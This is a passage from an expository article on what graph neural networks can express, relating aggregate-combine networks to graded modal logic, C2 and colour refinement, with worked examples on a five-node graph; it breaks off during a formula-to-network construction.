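# What graph neural networks can express: first-order logic, Presburger logic, and the gap between separating graphs and computing functions

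## What do graph neural networks compute, and what can a logic say about a graph?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes together with edges that each join two nodes. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and so can a road network or a social network. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2026) lists molecular property prediction, traffic forecasting and personalised recommendation among the uses of GNNs. Some GNNs return one answer for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Others return an answer for each node, such as whether a service should recommend that person. Theorists who study what GNNs can express work mostly with yes-or-no answers for single nodes. A logical formula can also be true or false at a node,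 so a network and a formula can be compared directly.

An ordinary neural network maps a vector of fixed length to another vector, which makes it a poor fit for graphs. Kostylev calculates in *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks (A Logician's View)* that for a grid of 250 by 250 nodes with one number at each node, a first hidden layer of 500 neurons needs 31,250,000 weights. Such a network also needs the nodes in some order, and it can give different answers for different orderings of the same graph. And a network built for 50 nodes cannot process a graph of 51. A GNN avoids these problems by running the same small computation, with the same weights, at every node.

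### Graphs, marked nodes and the layer formula

The graphs here are finite and undirected, no edge joins a node to itself, and every node has a colour from a fixed finite list. The neighbours of a node v are the nodes that share an edge with v. A graph G with one marked node v is a *pointed graph*, written (G, v). A *node classifier* is a function that takes a pointed graph and returns true or false. It must respect isomorphism, which means that if a renaming of the nodes turns one graph into another and preserves edges and colours, the classifier returns the same value at corresponding nodes.

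A GNN starts by giving each node v a vector x(v) that encodes its colour. With the two colours red and blue, a red node gets (1, 0) and a blue node gets (0, 1). The network then works in layers, and each layer replaces every node's vector by a new one. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, define a layer by a formula that, on undirected graphs, comes to this:

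x′(v) = f( C·x(v) + A·(sum of x(u) over all neighbours u of v) + R·(sum of x(u) over all nodes u) + b )

Here x(v) is the old vector of v and x′(v) the new one. C, A and R are weight matrices. C acts on the node's own vector, A on the sum of its neighbours' vectors, and R on the sum of all node vectors in the graph, called the *global readout*. The bias b is a constant vector. If the old vectors have p entries and the new ones q, each matrix has q rows and p columns, and b has q entries. The *activation function* f acts on each entry separately. Different layers may have different weights, but within a layer the weights are the same at every node and on every graph. After the last layer, the network accepts v if the first entry of its vector is at least 1/2, and rejects v otherwise. Benedikt and colleagues chose 1/2 for convenience, and other thresholds give the same results.

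Without f, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. Two choices of f are common in the theory. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers by 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Truncated ReLU is min(1, max(0, x)), which also replaces numbers above 1 by 1. ReLU can output arbitrarily large numbers, unlike truncated ReLU, and the network's expressive power depends heavily on this difference.

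A network in which every R is zero is an *aggregate-combine GNN*, or AC-GNN. Information in it moves along edges only, one step per layer, so with L layers the answer at v depends only on nodes within L steps of v. A network that also uses the readout is an *aggregate-combine-readout GNN*, or ACR-GNN. The names come from Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, who gave both architectures a far more general definition than the formula above. In their version, layer i of an AC-GNN computes

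x′(v) = COM( x(v), AGG( the multiset of x(u) over all neighbours u of v ) )

where a multiset is a collection in which repetitions count but order does not. AGG may be any function from multisets of vectors to vectors, and COM any function that turns the two resulting vectors into a new one. An ACR-GNN gives COM a third argument, READ, which is any function of the multiset of all nodes' vectors. The final decision may be any true-or-false function of the last vector. Nothing in this definition is specifically neural, as Kostylev remarks. It covers networks that take the maximum or the average over the neighbours, and it also covers functions that no computer could calculate.

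In a *simple* GNN, AGG and READ are sums and COM is a linear map followed by a fixed f, as in the first formula, with a threshold at the end. Barceló and colleagues built simple GNNs to prove most of their results about what a GNN can do, but they proved their impossibility results for arbitrary AGG and COM.

Conventions differ slightly between papers. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, call a network "simple" only if it uses ReLU, while Barceló and colleagues allow other functions f and use truncated ReLU in their main constructions. Benedikt and colleagues require rational weights. Several papers cover directed graphs, where a layer may sum over incoming and outgoing edges separately, with a matrix for each.

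### Two layers by hand

The example graph has five nodes, a, b, c, d and e. Edges join a, b and c in a triangle, and two more edges join c to d and d to e. Node c is blue and the other four are red.

The example network has two layers and uses truncated ReLU as its activation function. After the first layer, each node's vector has a single entry. Layer one has C = (0, 0), A = (1, 0), R = (0, 0) and b = −1, so it counts a node's red neighbours, subtracts 1 and applies truncated ReLU. Layer two has C = −1, A = −1, R = 1 and b = 0, so it sums the layer-one values over the whole graph, then subtracts the values of the node and its neighbours.

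| Node | Start vector | Neighbours' sum | Before f, layer one | Value after layer one | Neighbours' sum | Before f, layer two | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| b | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| c | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| d | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
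| e | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

The network accepts e and rejects the other four nodes. After layer one, the value is 1 at exactly the nodes with at least two red neighbours, here only c. (A node with no red neighbour would reach −1, which f would raise to 0.) The total over the graph is therefore 1, the first number in each entry of the second-last column. At each node v, layer two counts the nodes with at least two red neighbours that are neither v nor a neighbour of v, and f caps this count at 1. So the network accepts v exactly when some node other than v and not joined to it has at least two red neighbours. This holds on every graph, of any size, with the same weights.

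With ReLU instead of truncated ReLU, c would have the value 2 after the first layer and e would have the value 2 after the last. The decisions in this case would be the same.

### First-order logic on graphs

The condition in the example can also be written as a formula. *First-order logic* (FO) has variables x, y, z and so on, which stand for nodes. Its basic statements, called atoms, are E(x, y), meaning that an edge joins x and y; x = y; and one statement per colour, such as Red(x). Larger formulas arise from smaller ones through ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and through two quantifiers: ∃y, "there is a node y such that", and ∀y, "for every node y". A variable that no quantifier governs is *free*. A formula φ(x) whose only free variable is x is a node classifier, since at each node v it is either true or false. Logicians write G ⊨ φ(v) when it is true. For instance,

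Red(x) ∧ ∃y (E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y))

means that x is red and has a blue neighbour. In the five-node graph it is true at a, b and d.

First-order logic can express counts, but larger counts need more variables. "x has at least two red neighbours" becomes ∃y ∃z (E(x, y) ∧ E(x, z) ∧ ¬(y = z) ∧ Red(y) ∧ Red(z)), and "at least ten" needs ten quantified variables. A *counting quantifier* ∃≥k y, "there are at least k nodes y such that", shortens the first formula to ∃≥2 y (E(x, y) ∧ Red(y)). Counting quantifiers add no power to full first-order logic, where the longer formula is always available, but they do when the number of variables is limited. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example ∀x ∃≥d y E(x, y), which means that every node has at least d neighbours. This formula uses two variables and nests its quantifiers two deep, while any equivalent without counting quantifiers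 needs at least d + 1 variables and a nesting depth of at least d + 1.

The logic C2 is first-order logic with counting quantifiers and only two variables, x and y. A formula may use them again and again, and an inner quantifier over x simply overrides the outer meaning of x. The example network computes the C2 formula

∃y ( ¬E(x, y) ∧ ¬(x = y) ∧ ∃≥2 x (E(y, x) ∧ Red(x)) )

The last part is a condition on y alone, that y has at least two red neighbours. It reuses the variable x, which here no longer refers to the node being classified. Barceló and colleagues use a similar formula and point out that, without counting quantifiers, it needs three variables.

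*Graded modal logic* (GML) is the part of C2 in which every quantifier ranges over neighbours only. Its formulas are the colours, the combinations of GML formulas by ¬ and ∧, and

∃≥k y (E(x, y) ∧ φ(y))

where φ is again a GML formula. Logicians often write this last form as ◇≥k φ, with no variables at all. Other literatures have their own names for the same logic: GC2, for the guarded fragment of C2, and in knowledge representation ALCQ, a logic on which the Web Ontology Language relies. An example is

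Red(x) ∧ ∃y (E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x (E(y, x) ∧ Red(x)))

The formula "x is red and has a neighbour with at least two red neighbours" is true at a, b and d. The example network's formula is not in GML as written, because its outer quantifier ranges over nodes that are not neighbours of x. A GML formula with quantifiers nested q deep depends only on nodes within q steps of x, much as an AC-GNN with L layers depends only on nodes within L steps.

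Some short first-order formulas lie beyond both. "x lies on a triangle" is

∃y ∃z (E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(z, x))

and it is true at a, b and c and false at d and e. Checking it means keeping hold of x while moving to y and then to z, so as to test whether z leads back to x. With two variables, the step from y to z has to reuse the name x, and the starting node is lost. No trick with counting quantifiers repairs this, and an old algorithm for comparing graphs shows why.

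### Colour refinement

*Colour refinement* groups the nodes of a graph by their surroundings. Each node starts with its given colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour that records its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. Two nodes therefore have the same colour after a round only if they had the same colour before it and had equally many neighbours of each colour. The classes of nodes that share a colour can split but never merge, and the algorithm stops after the first round that splits no class.

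On the five-node graph the run goes as follows:

| Round | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | red | blue | red | red |
| 1 | red, with one red and one blue neighbour: *orange* | *orange* | blue, with three red neighbours: *navy* | *orange* | red, with one red neighbour: *pink* |
| 2 | orange, with one orange and one navy neighbour | same as a | navy, with three orange neighbours | orange, with one navy and one pink neighbour | pink, with one orange neighbour |

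The new colour names are only abbreviations. Round 1 separates e from the other red nodes because e has no blue neighbour. Round 2 separates a from d because the neighbours of a are now orange and navy, while those of d are navy and pink. Round 3 splits no class, so the final classes are {a, b}, {c}, {d} and {e}. Nodes a and b always get the same colour because swapping them maps the graph onto itself. On a graph with n nodes and m edges, the colouring settles in fewer than n rounds, and a good implementation finds the final classes in time proportional to (n + m)·log n.

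Schwarzentruber (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, shows how to write, for each colour of round t, a formula of graded modal logic (GML) of nesting depth t that is true at precisely the nodes with that colour. Orange, for example, is "red, with exactly one red neighbour, exactly one blue neighbour and no others". Grohe proves that two nodes have the same colour after t rounds exactly when they satisfy the same GML formulas of nesting depth at most t. Nodes a and d have the same colour after one round, so no formula of depth one distinguishes them. The depth-two formula "some neighbour has fewer than two neighbours" does, since it is true at d, because of its neighbour e, and false at a.

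Colour refinement is nearly the same procedure as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL), and many authors use the two names interchangeably, but 1-WL also records the colours of the nodes that are *not* neighbours. Grohe shows that this makes no difference when telling two whole graphs apart by their multisets of final colours. It can matter when comparing single nodes in different graphs. For example, a node on a cycle of five and a node on a cycle of six have the same colour in every round of colour refinement, but 1-WL separates them after one round because the larger cycle has more non-neighbours to count. Colour refinement therefore corresponds to GML, and 1-WL to C2.

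Colour refinement cannot distinguish a ring of six red nodes from two separate triangles of red nodes. Every node in both graphs is red and has two red neighbours, so all twelve nodes share the same colour after every round. Two graphs that colour refinement cannot tell apart satisfy the same C2 formulas without free variables. If C2 had a formula φ(x) for "x lies on a triangle", then ∃x φ(x) would be true of the two triangles and false of the ring. So neither C2 nor its fragment GML has such a formula.

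A round of colour refinement, like a layer of an AC-GNN, updates each node using its own state and those of its neighbours. Refinement keeps all the information a node receives, while the network can lose some by compressing it into a vector, so no AC-GNN can separate two nodes to which colour refinement gives the same colour.

### When a logic matches a class of networks

A network *captures* a formula φ(x) if, for every graph G and every node v of G, the network accepts (G, v) exactly when G ⊨ φ(v). The same network, with a fixed number of layers and fixed weights, must do this for graphs of every size. Kostylev notes that people use "a GNN" both for a network with specific weights and for an architecture whose weights are not yet set. The definition of capturing applies to the first, and a class of networks is a set of such networks.

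A logic matches a class of networks if every formula of the logic with one free variable has a network in the class that captures it, and every network in the class computes a classifier that some formula of the logic expresses. The logic is a lower bound on what the class can do if only the first condition is known to hold, and an upper bound if only the second is. Translating formulas into networks shows that suitable weights exist, though it leaves open whether training would find them. Translating networks into formulas turns a table of weights into a statement that a person or program can reason about.

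Exact matches of this kind exist, but the logic often has to be unusual. *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2026) shows that AC-GNNs with arbitrary aggregation functions match an infinitary version of GML, whose formulas may be infinitely long. Benedikt and colleagues match networks with activation functions like truncated ReLU to a logic with *Presburger quantifiers*, which compare integer-weighted sums of node counts with a constant.

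First-order logic cannot express everything that even simple graph neural networks compute. Grohe's example is the classifier "v has twice as many neighbours of one colour as of another", which a simple AC-GNN computes but no first-order formula expresses. Many theorems therefore make a weaker claim, which holds *relative to first-order logic*. They show that, among the classifiers that some first-order formula expresses, a class of networks computes exactly those that a given smaller logic expresses. Such a theorem does not cover what the networks compute outside first-order logic. It is easy to confuse with a theorem that matches the networks to a logic exactly, because the two are stated in almost the same way.

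## Why is telling two graphs apart not the same as expressing a function?

To capture a formula, a network must give the right answer on every graph with one fixed set of weights. The most famous theorem about GNNs concerns a weaker property, which is whether some network gives different outputs for two given inputs. The theorem is usually summarized as saying that GNNs are as powerful as the Weisfeiler-Leman test, but this describes only which inputs networks can tell apart, not which functions they compute.

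### Where the words "there is a network" stand

Let P be a node classifier, such as "v has a blue neighbour", and fix a class of networks, such as all AC-GNNs with ReLU. Theorists use three notions of what networks in the class can do with P.

| Notion | Definition | The network may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | For every two pointed graphs on which P differs, there is a network in the class that gives them different outputs. | the two inputs |
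| Non-uniform expressibility | For every n, there is a network in the class that computes P on all graphs with at most n nodes. | the number n |
| Uniform expressibility | There is a network in the class that computes P on all graphs. | nothing |

The definitions differ in what is fixed before the network is chosen. A class of networks captures a formula if it uniformly expresses the formula's classifier, meaning that a single network computes the classifier on every graph. The *separation power* of a class is the set of input pairs that at least one of its networks separates.

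Uniform expressibility implies non-uniform expressibility, which in turn implies separation, since for any two inputs we can take n to be the size of the larger graph. Getting from separation back to non-uniform expressibility takes little more work. There are only finitely many pointed graphs with at most n nodes and colours from a fixed list, so finitely many networks are enough to separate all the pairs on which P differs. These networks can run side by side as blocks of a single larger network. Extra layers with A = 0 and R = 0 then act at each node like an ordinary neural network, and an ordinary ReLU network can send any finite list of vectors to any chosen values, here 1 where P is true and 0 where it is false.

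Rosenbluth (2025), in *On The Uniform Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, compares a network built like this to a lookup table for finitely many graphs, whereas a network that expresses P uniformly computes an algorithm. He argues that non-uniform results matter little in practice, because the networks may be far too large to build, and even those of moderate size are correct only up to the graph size they were built or trained for. His group's experiments showed such failures on larger graphs. If a function is uniformly expressible, a network trained on small graphs could at least also be correct on large ones.

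An intermediate notion allows the network to depend on n, but its size may grow only polynomially with n. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2024) matches bounded-depth families of such networks to a guarded logic with arithmetic on numbers.

### The separation theorem

Two groups, one led by Christopher Morris and one by Keyulu Xu, proved the separation theorem independently in 2019. It has two halves.

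If colour refinement gives two pointed graphs the same colour after L rounds, every AC-GNN with L layers gives them the same vector, whatever its functions AGG and COM are. The proof is by induction on the rounds. If two nodes have the same colour after round t + 1, then after round t they had the same colour and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. Suppose equal colours imply equal vectors up to layer t. Then AGG and COM receive the same vector and the same multiset of neighbour vectors for both nodes, so the two nodes also have equal vectors at layer t + 1.

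*For every n, some network separates as much as colour refinement does on graphs with at most n nodes.* This network needs only sums for its aggregation. Grohe presents the construction of Xu and colleagues, which writes a multiset of colours into the digits of one number. The five-node graph from the previous section shows how it works. With n = 5 the construction uses base 2n = 10, so ordinary decimals will do. Red nodes start with 0.1 and blue nodes with 0.01, and each node then computes its own number plus twice the sum of its neighbours' numbers:

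| Node | Calculation | Result | Colour after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.1 + 2 · (0.1 + 0.01) | 0.32 | orange |
| c | 0.01 + 2 · (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) | 0.61 | navy |
| d | 0.1 + 2 · (0.01 + 0.1) | 0.32 | orange |
| e | 0.1 + 2 · 0.1 | 0.30 | pink |

Each result determines the colour. Doubling the neighbours' codes leaves only the node's own colour with an odd digit. In 0.61, the digit 6 stands for three red neighbours, and the digit 1 means that the node itself is blue and has no blue neighbours. COM then replaces every possible result with a new code, say 0.1 for orange, 0.01 for navy and 0.001 for pink, and the next layer repeats the calculation. Node a now gets 0.1 + 2 · (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.32 and node d gets 0.1 + 2 · (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.122, so the network separates them in the same round as colour refinement does.

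The construction depends on n in three places. The base has to exceed twice the number of neighbours so that no digit overflows. In base 10, a red node with ten blue neighbours gets 0.1 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.30, the same as node e. The number of colours also grows with n, so COM has to handle more codes. Finally, colour refinement can take up to n − 1 rounds to settle, and each round needs a layer. Schwarzentruber restates both halves of the theorem in his lecture notes and calls the second a partial answer, because it supplies one network for each graph size.

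Grohe also compares the networks from the two original proofs. The network from the proof above may be exponentially large in n and may use numbers with exponentially many digits. Morris and colleagues explicitly construct a network of polynomial size. Later work reduced the message length to O(log n) bits. All of these improvements are within the non-uniform setting.

### Why graphs and nodes come apart

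Well before GNNs were introduced, Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that two nodes have the same 1-WL colour after t rounds exactly when they satisfy the same C2 formulas of nesting depth at most t. Colour refinement corresponds to GML in the same way, so some AC-GNN separates two nodes exactly when some GML formula does. Likewise, some ACR-GNN separates two nodes exactly when some C2 formula does.

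Colour refinement and 1-WL nevertheless separate the same pairs of whole graphs. If two graphs have different numbers of nodes of some colour after a round, colour refinement has already separated them. If the numbers are equal for every colour, counting non-neighbours adds nothing. For example, the number of orange non-neighbours of a node is the number of orange nodes in the graph, minus the node's orange neighbours, minus one if the node itself is orange. The first number is the same in both graphs, and colour refinement already records the node's neighbours and its own colour.

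For single nodes in different graphs, the totals may differ. In the earlier example of the cycles with five and six nodes, no AC-GNN separates a node on one cycle from a node on the other, but an ACR-GNN does so with one readout that counts the nodes. Hauke and Wałęga show that the two algorithms agree on nodes whenever colour refinement does not separate the graphs that contain them.

### An even number of neighbours

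The classifier P, "v has an even number of neighbours", passes the separation test. If P differs on two pointed graphs, their marked nodes have different numbers of neighbours, say d and a larger number d′. A one-layer network that counts neighbours, subtracts d′ − 1 and applies truncated ReLU outputs 1 at the node with d′ neighbours and 0 at the other.

A single network separates all these pairs. With ReLU, one layer can output d, the number of neighbours, so the vector then holds everything needed to decide P on graphs of every size. The network still has to compute whether d is even or odd.

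For d up to a fixed bound, a few more layers do this by folding the number line. Suppose d is at most 8. The network replaces d by |d − 4|, which has the same parity as d and lies between 0 and 4. It replaces the result by its distance from 2, which lies between 0 and 2, and that by its distance from 1, which is 1 if d is even and 0 if d is odd. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For d = 5 the values are 1, 1, 0, and the network rejects. For d = 6 they are 2, 0, 1, and it accepts. Each further fold doubles the range, so P is non-uniformly expressible with networks whose depth grows only like the logarithm of n. But each network accepts every number past its range, whether even or odd. In the example above, d = 9 gives the values 5, 3, 2, and the network accepts.

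No choice of weights avoids this. To see why, it is enough to look at stars, graphs in which a centre has d neighbours, the leaves, and no other edges exist. All nodes are red. Take any simple AC-GNN with ReLU, or with another activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. The leaves of a star are interchangeable, so after t layers they all have the same vector. Call it l(t), call the centre's vector c(t), and treat both as functions of d. The centre receives d copies of the leaf vector, and each leaf receives the centre's vector, so

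c(t+1) = f( C·c(t) + d·A·l(t) + b )

l(t+1) = f( C·l(t) + A·c(t) + b )

We show by induction on the number of layers that, once d is large enough, every entry of both vectors is a polynomial in d. At the start the entries are constants. If the claim holds after t layers, the expressions inside f are also polynomials for large d, because adding polynomials or multiplying them by d gives polynomials. A polynomial in d is either constant or tends to plus or minus infinity, so from some d onwards it stays on a single straight piece of f, where the output is again a polynomial. For example, ReLU(d² − 100d) is 0 up to d = 100 and equals d² − 100d from then on.

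The network accepts the centre if the first entry of the centre's last vector is at least 1/2. For large d this entry is a polynomial in d, so from some d onwards it is either always at least 1/2 or always below. The network therefore accepts the centres of all large stars or rejects them all, while P keeps alternating as d grows.

The argument holds for any real weights. It also covers ACR-GNNs, because the readout adds c(t) + d·l(t), which is a polynomial too. But it needs the activation function to be piecewise linear. With the activation function cos(πx), a single layer computes P on all graphs, since cos(πd) is 1 for even d and −1 for odd d. If the network takes the mean or the maximum over the neighbours instead of the sum, the centre's vector is the same for all stars with at least one leaf, so the network cannot even separate them. Rosenbluth's thesis applies the same method to mean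 and maximum aggregation and shows that neither kind of network can approximate the number of neighbours.

GML has the same gap. For any two stars of different sizes, there is a k for which the formula ∃≥k y E(x, y) separates them. But a single formula contains finitely many thresholds, and if the largest is m, the formula has the same truth value at the centres of all stars with m or more leaves.

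### Networks with arbitrary functions

The general definition of an AC-GNN allows AGG and COM to be any functions, not just sums and piecewise linear functions. A class of pointed graphs is *closed under ℓ rounds of colour refinement* if, whenever it contains one pointed graph, it contains all others that have the same colour after ℓ rounds. By the first half of the separation theorem, the pointed graphs that an ℓ-layer AC-GNN accepts always form such a class. Hauke and Wałęga show that the converse also holds when AGG and COM can be arbitrary functions, so for every such class, some ℓ-layer AC-GNN accepts exactly the pointed graphs in it.

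The construction resembles the one with decimals, but without a bound on n. A colour is a finite nest of multisets, so we can number all the colours that can occur as 0, 1, 2 and so on. AGG maps each multiset of colour numbers to a distinct code, and COM maps a node's current number and this code to the number of its next colour. After ℓ layers each node holds the number of its ℓ-round colour, and the final decision can accept any set of numbers.

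The matching logic is *infinitary GML*, which allows conjunctions and disjunctions of infinitely many formulas as long as the quantifier nesting depth is finite. A class closed under ℓ rounds is a union of colours, and each colour has its own GML formula, so the (usually infinite) disjunction of these formulas defines the class. Conversely, suppose two nodes in two finite graphs have the same colour after ℓ rounds. Counting thresholds above the number of nodes make no difference in these graphs, so only finitely many formulas of depth ℓ differ there, and every infinite conjunction or disjunction is equivalent to a finite one. The two nodes therefore satisfy the same infinitary formulas of depth ℓ.

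Hauke and Wałęga state the match for all depths together. They also prove that the match holds when COM is only a linear map followed by ReLU and the decision is a threshold, as long as AGG can be any function, so the expressive power can come from aggregation alone. With a readout, the corresponding logic is infinitary C2.

Parity now takes one layer, and its formula is the disjunction, over all even k, of "x has exactly k neighbours". In place of the even numbers one can put any set S of natural numbers. If S is the set of numbers of computer programs that eventually halt, no algorithm can decide whether a number belongs to it, and yet a one-layer AC-GNN "computes" whether a node's number of neighbours is in S. Hauke and Wałęga use such sets to show that infinitary logic goes beyond anything computable. (The formula in their paper has "at least k neighbours" where it needs "exactly k".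 With "at least", the disjunction over S only states that the number of neighbours is no smaller than the smallest member of S.)

So the theorem marks the outer limit of what message passing with a fixed number of layers can express, but it does not describe a network that anyone could run. No AC-GNN can express a classifier that infinitary GML cannot define. If an AC-GNN cannot express a classifier that the logic does define, its arithmetic is too weak.

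### Fixed depth and restricted arithmetic

Parity isolates the effect of restricted arithmetic, because one layer gathers all the information but piecewise-linear functions cannot compute parity from it. The classifier "some path leads from v to a blue node" shows the effect of fixed depth. If it is true at v and false at w, then for some r a path of r steps leads from v to a blue node and no such path starts at w. A GML formula of depth r expresses the property "some path of r steps leads to a blue node", so colour refinement separates v from w. The classifier therefore passes the separation test, and on graphs with at most n nodes a network with n − 1 layers computes it. But an AC-GNN with ℓ layers, even one that uses arbitrary functions, gives the same answer at the end of a long red path whether or not a blue node lies ℓ + 1 steps away, because information from that node cannot reach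 the end of the path in ℓ layers.

Rosenbluth's thesis lists three limits on what a GNN can express: the message-passing scheme, the fixed number of rounds and the functions inside the layers. Message passing limits every network to what colour refinement can distinguish, under all three notions in the table. The other two limits disappear when the network may grow with the graph, so they account for the whole gap between separation and uniform expressibility.

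Whether v has a neighbour with more neighbours than v can be determined from two rounds of colour refinement, but Hauke and Wałęga cite a proof that a GNN with sum aggregation cannot express this property.

### How many classes a single network can tell apart

The parity argument gives one function that no piecewise-linear sum network can express. Rosenbluth (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, measures the loss more generally by fixing one network, running it on all graphs with n nodes, and counting the distinct values it produces at their nodes. This is the number of classes into which the network sorts the nodes, and one can count the classes for colour refinement in the same way.

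His theorem assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers, that its message and combination functions are ordinary ReLU networks with rational weights, and that all nodes start with the value 1. It also assumes that the aggregation functions are *logarithmic*, meaning that if a multiset has n members and each takes a number of bits at most proportional to log n, then so does the result. The output has a fixed number of entries, but the aggregation function may otherwise be any computable one. Rosenbluth counts sum, mean and maximum as logarithmic. To his knowledge, the only architectures in use that may not meet this condition are attention networks and graph transformers, whose softmax aggregation involves exponentials. He leaves the analysis of softmax open.

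Under these hypotheses the number of classes is at most polynomial in n, both for nodes and, if the network ends with a readout, for whole graphs. The proof works by counting bits. All nodes start alike, so a node's final value depends only on the vectors it received from the aggregation in each layer. A ReLU network increases the bit length of its input by at most a constant factor, and a logarithmic aggregation keeps that length proportional to log n. After a fixed number of layers, all the vectors a node has received therefore take at most K·log n bits together, where the constant K depends on the network. This allows only about n^K different sequences of vectors. Rosenbluth also proves a weaker bound for *sublinear* aggregations, whose outputs have far fewer than n bits whenever their inputs do. The number of classes may then grow faster than any polynomial, but it grows more slowly than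 an exponential.

Two rounds of colour refinement already produce exponentially many classes. Rosenbluth's example has 2n + 1 nodes: a centre, n middle nodes next to it, and n outer nodes. Each middle node has edges to any number of the outer nodes from 0 to n, and different middle nodes may share outer nodes. After two rounds, the centres of two such graphs have different colours whenever the graphs differ in how many middle nodes have each degree (number of neighbours). He concludes that there are at least as many colours as ways to choose n − 1 things from 2n − 1, which is 92,378 for graphs with 21 nodes and more than 10²⁸ for graphs with 101. As n grows, the number of classes of any fixed network, divided by the number of colours after two rounds, tends to 0.

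If all nodes start with the same colour, the colour after one round is the degree, which a single sum layer computes on graphs of every size. Information is first lost in the second layer, where a node receives a multiset of numbers that can be as large as n. If the layer simply adds the neighbours' degrees, neighbours of degrees 1 and 4 give the same sum as neighbours of degrees 2 and 3. Another entry in the vector can separate these two pairs by adding up ReLU(degree − 2), which gives 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second. But a fixed network has a fixed number of entries, each with about log n bits, while the number of possible multisets grows exponentially, so on large enough graphs it cannot give every multiset a different vector.

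The theorem needs a correction for mean aggregation. Rosenbluth's proof that sum and mean are logarithmic bounds only the result's magnitude, and a small fraction can still take many bits to write. For example, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 has the denominator 210, and each new prime multiplies it further. This does not affect networks that only sum, because with fixed rational weights all values in a layer share one denominator that does not depend on the graph. For networks that mix sums with means, the polynomial bound fails in exact arithmetic. In one counterexample, a centre is joined to several middle nodes, and each middle node has a different prime number p of neighbours, namely the centre and p − 1 leaves. A sum layer can mark the centre with 1 and the leaves with 0. A mean layer then gives each middle node 1/p, and another sum layer gives the centre the sum of these fractions. Different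 sets of primes have different sums, and the number of sets that fit in a graph with n nodes grows faster than any polynomial in n. The bound holds again if the network rounds every result to a number of bits proportional to log n.

The paper also describes the number of graphs with n nodes as doubly exponential, but it grows only like 2 to the power of a constant times n². This is still far faster than any polynomial, and the comparison with colour refinement does not depend on the mistake.

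### What "networks match 1-WL" means

Rosenbluth concludes that the familiar claim that GNNs match colour refinement, or 1-WL, holds only in a weak, non-uniform sense, in which each graph size may need its own network. He considers this sense of limited practical relevance because it guarantees correct answers from a trained network only up to the largest graph size in its training data. *Repetition Makes Perfect* (Rosenbluth and Grohe, 2026) describes the power of networks with a fixed number of layers in the same terms.

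Papers still use the statement, sometimes with its condition. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) states that message passing coincides with the refinement step of 1-WL if the aggregation and update functions are injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The paper calls this an "injective idealization" and describes it as standard. The conditional statement is correct, but Rosenbluth's count shows that, for sum networks of fixed size, the condition fails from the second layer on if the graphs may be of any size.

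A three-layer network can separate two nodes that differ only in what lies three steps away, which two rounds of colour refinement cannot do, so the count does not imply that two rounds separate every pair the network separates. The count also puts no direct limit on yes-or-no classifiers. It rules out functions with exponentially many values, such as one that returns a different number for every two-round colour, because the network has too few classes, but a node classifier needs only two. Finding out which classifiers a fixed network computes requires looking at the functions themselves, as the star argument does for parity.

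## Which first-order properties can a network express by looking only at neighbours?

An AC-GNN can compute classifiers that no first-order formula defines, such as parity, and some first-order formulas, such as "x lies on a triangle", have no AC-GNN that captures them. Barceló and colleagues found exactly where the two overlap:

*Some AC-GNN captures a first-order formula φ(x) if and only if φ(x) is equivalent to a formula of graded modal logic (GML).*

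The match holds only for first-order properties, and AC-GNNs also compute properties outside first-order logic. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "v has more red than blue neighbours", which a ReLU network with sums can compute but no first-order formula can define.

A simple AC-GNN with truncated ReLU is enough for the step from a formula to a network, and the step from a network to a formula works for every AC-GNN, whatever its functions AGG and COM. So AC-GNNs with arbitrary functions can express no more first-order classifiers than those with sums and truncated ReLU, although they can express much more outside first-order logic.

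### From a formula to a network

The construction gives every subformula its own coordinate in the node vectors, which should be 1 at the nodes where the subformula is true and 0 at the others. List the subformulas as φ1, φ2 and so on, so that each comes after its own parts. Every layer then applies the same rules, where f is truncated ReLU:

| Subformula φi | New value of coordinate i |
|---|---|
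| a colour | f( xi ) |
| ¬φj | f( 1 − xj ) |
| φj ∧ φk | f( xj + xk − 1 ) |
| ∃≥N y (E(x, y) ∧ φj(y)) | f( (sum of xj over the neighbours) − N + 1 ) |

If the old values are correct, so are the new ones. For the last rule, suppose that m neighbours satisfy φj. If m ≥ N, then m − N + 1 is at least 1, and f maps it to 1. Otherwise it is at most 0, and f maps it to 0.

Take the formula "at least two neighbours are red and have a blue neighbour":

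∃≥2 y ( E(x, y) ∧ Red(y) ∧ ∃≥1 x (E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x)) )

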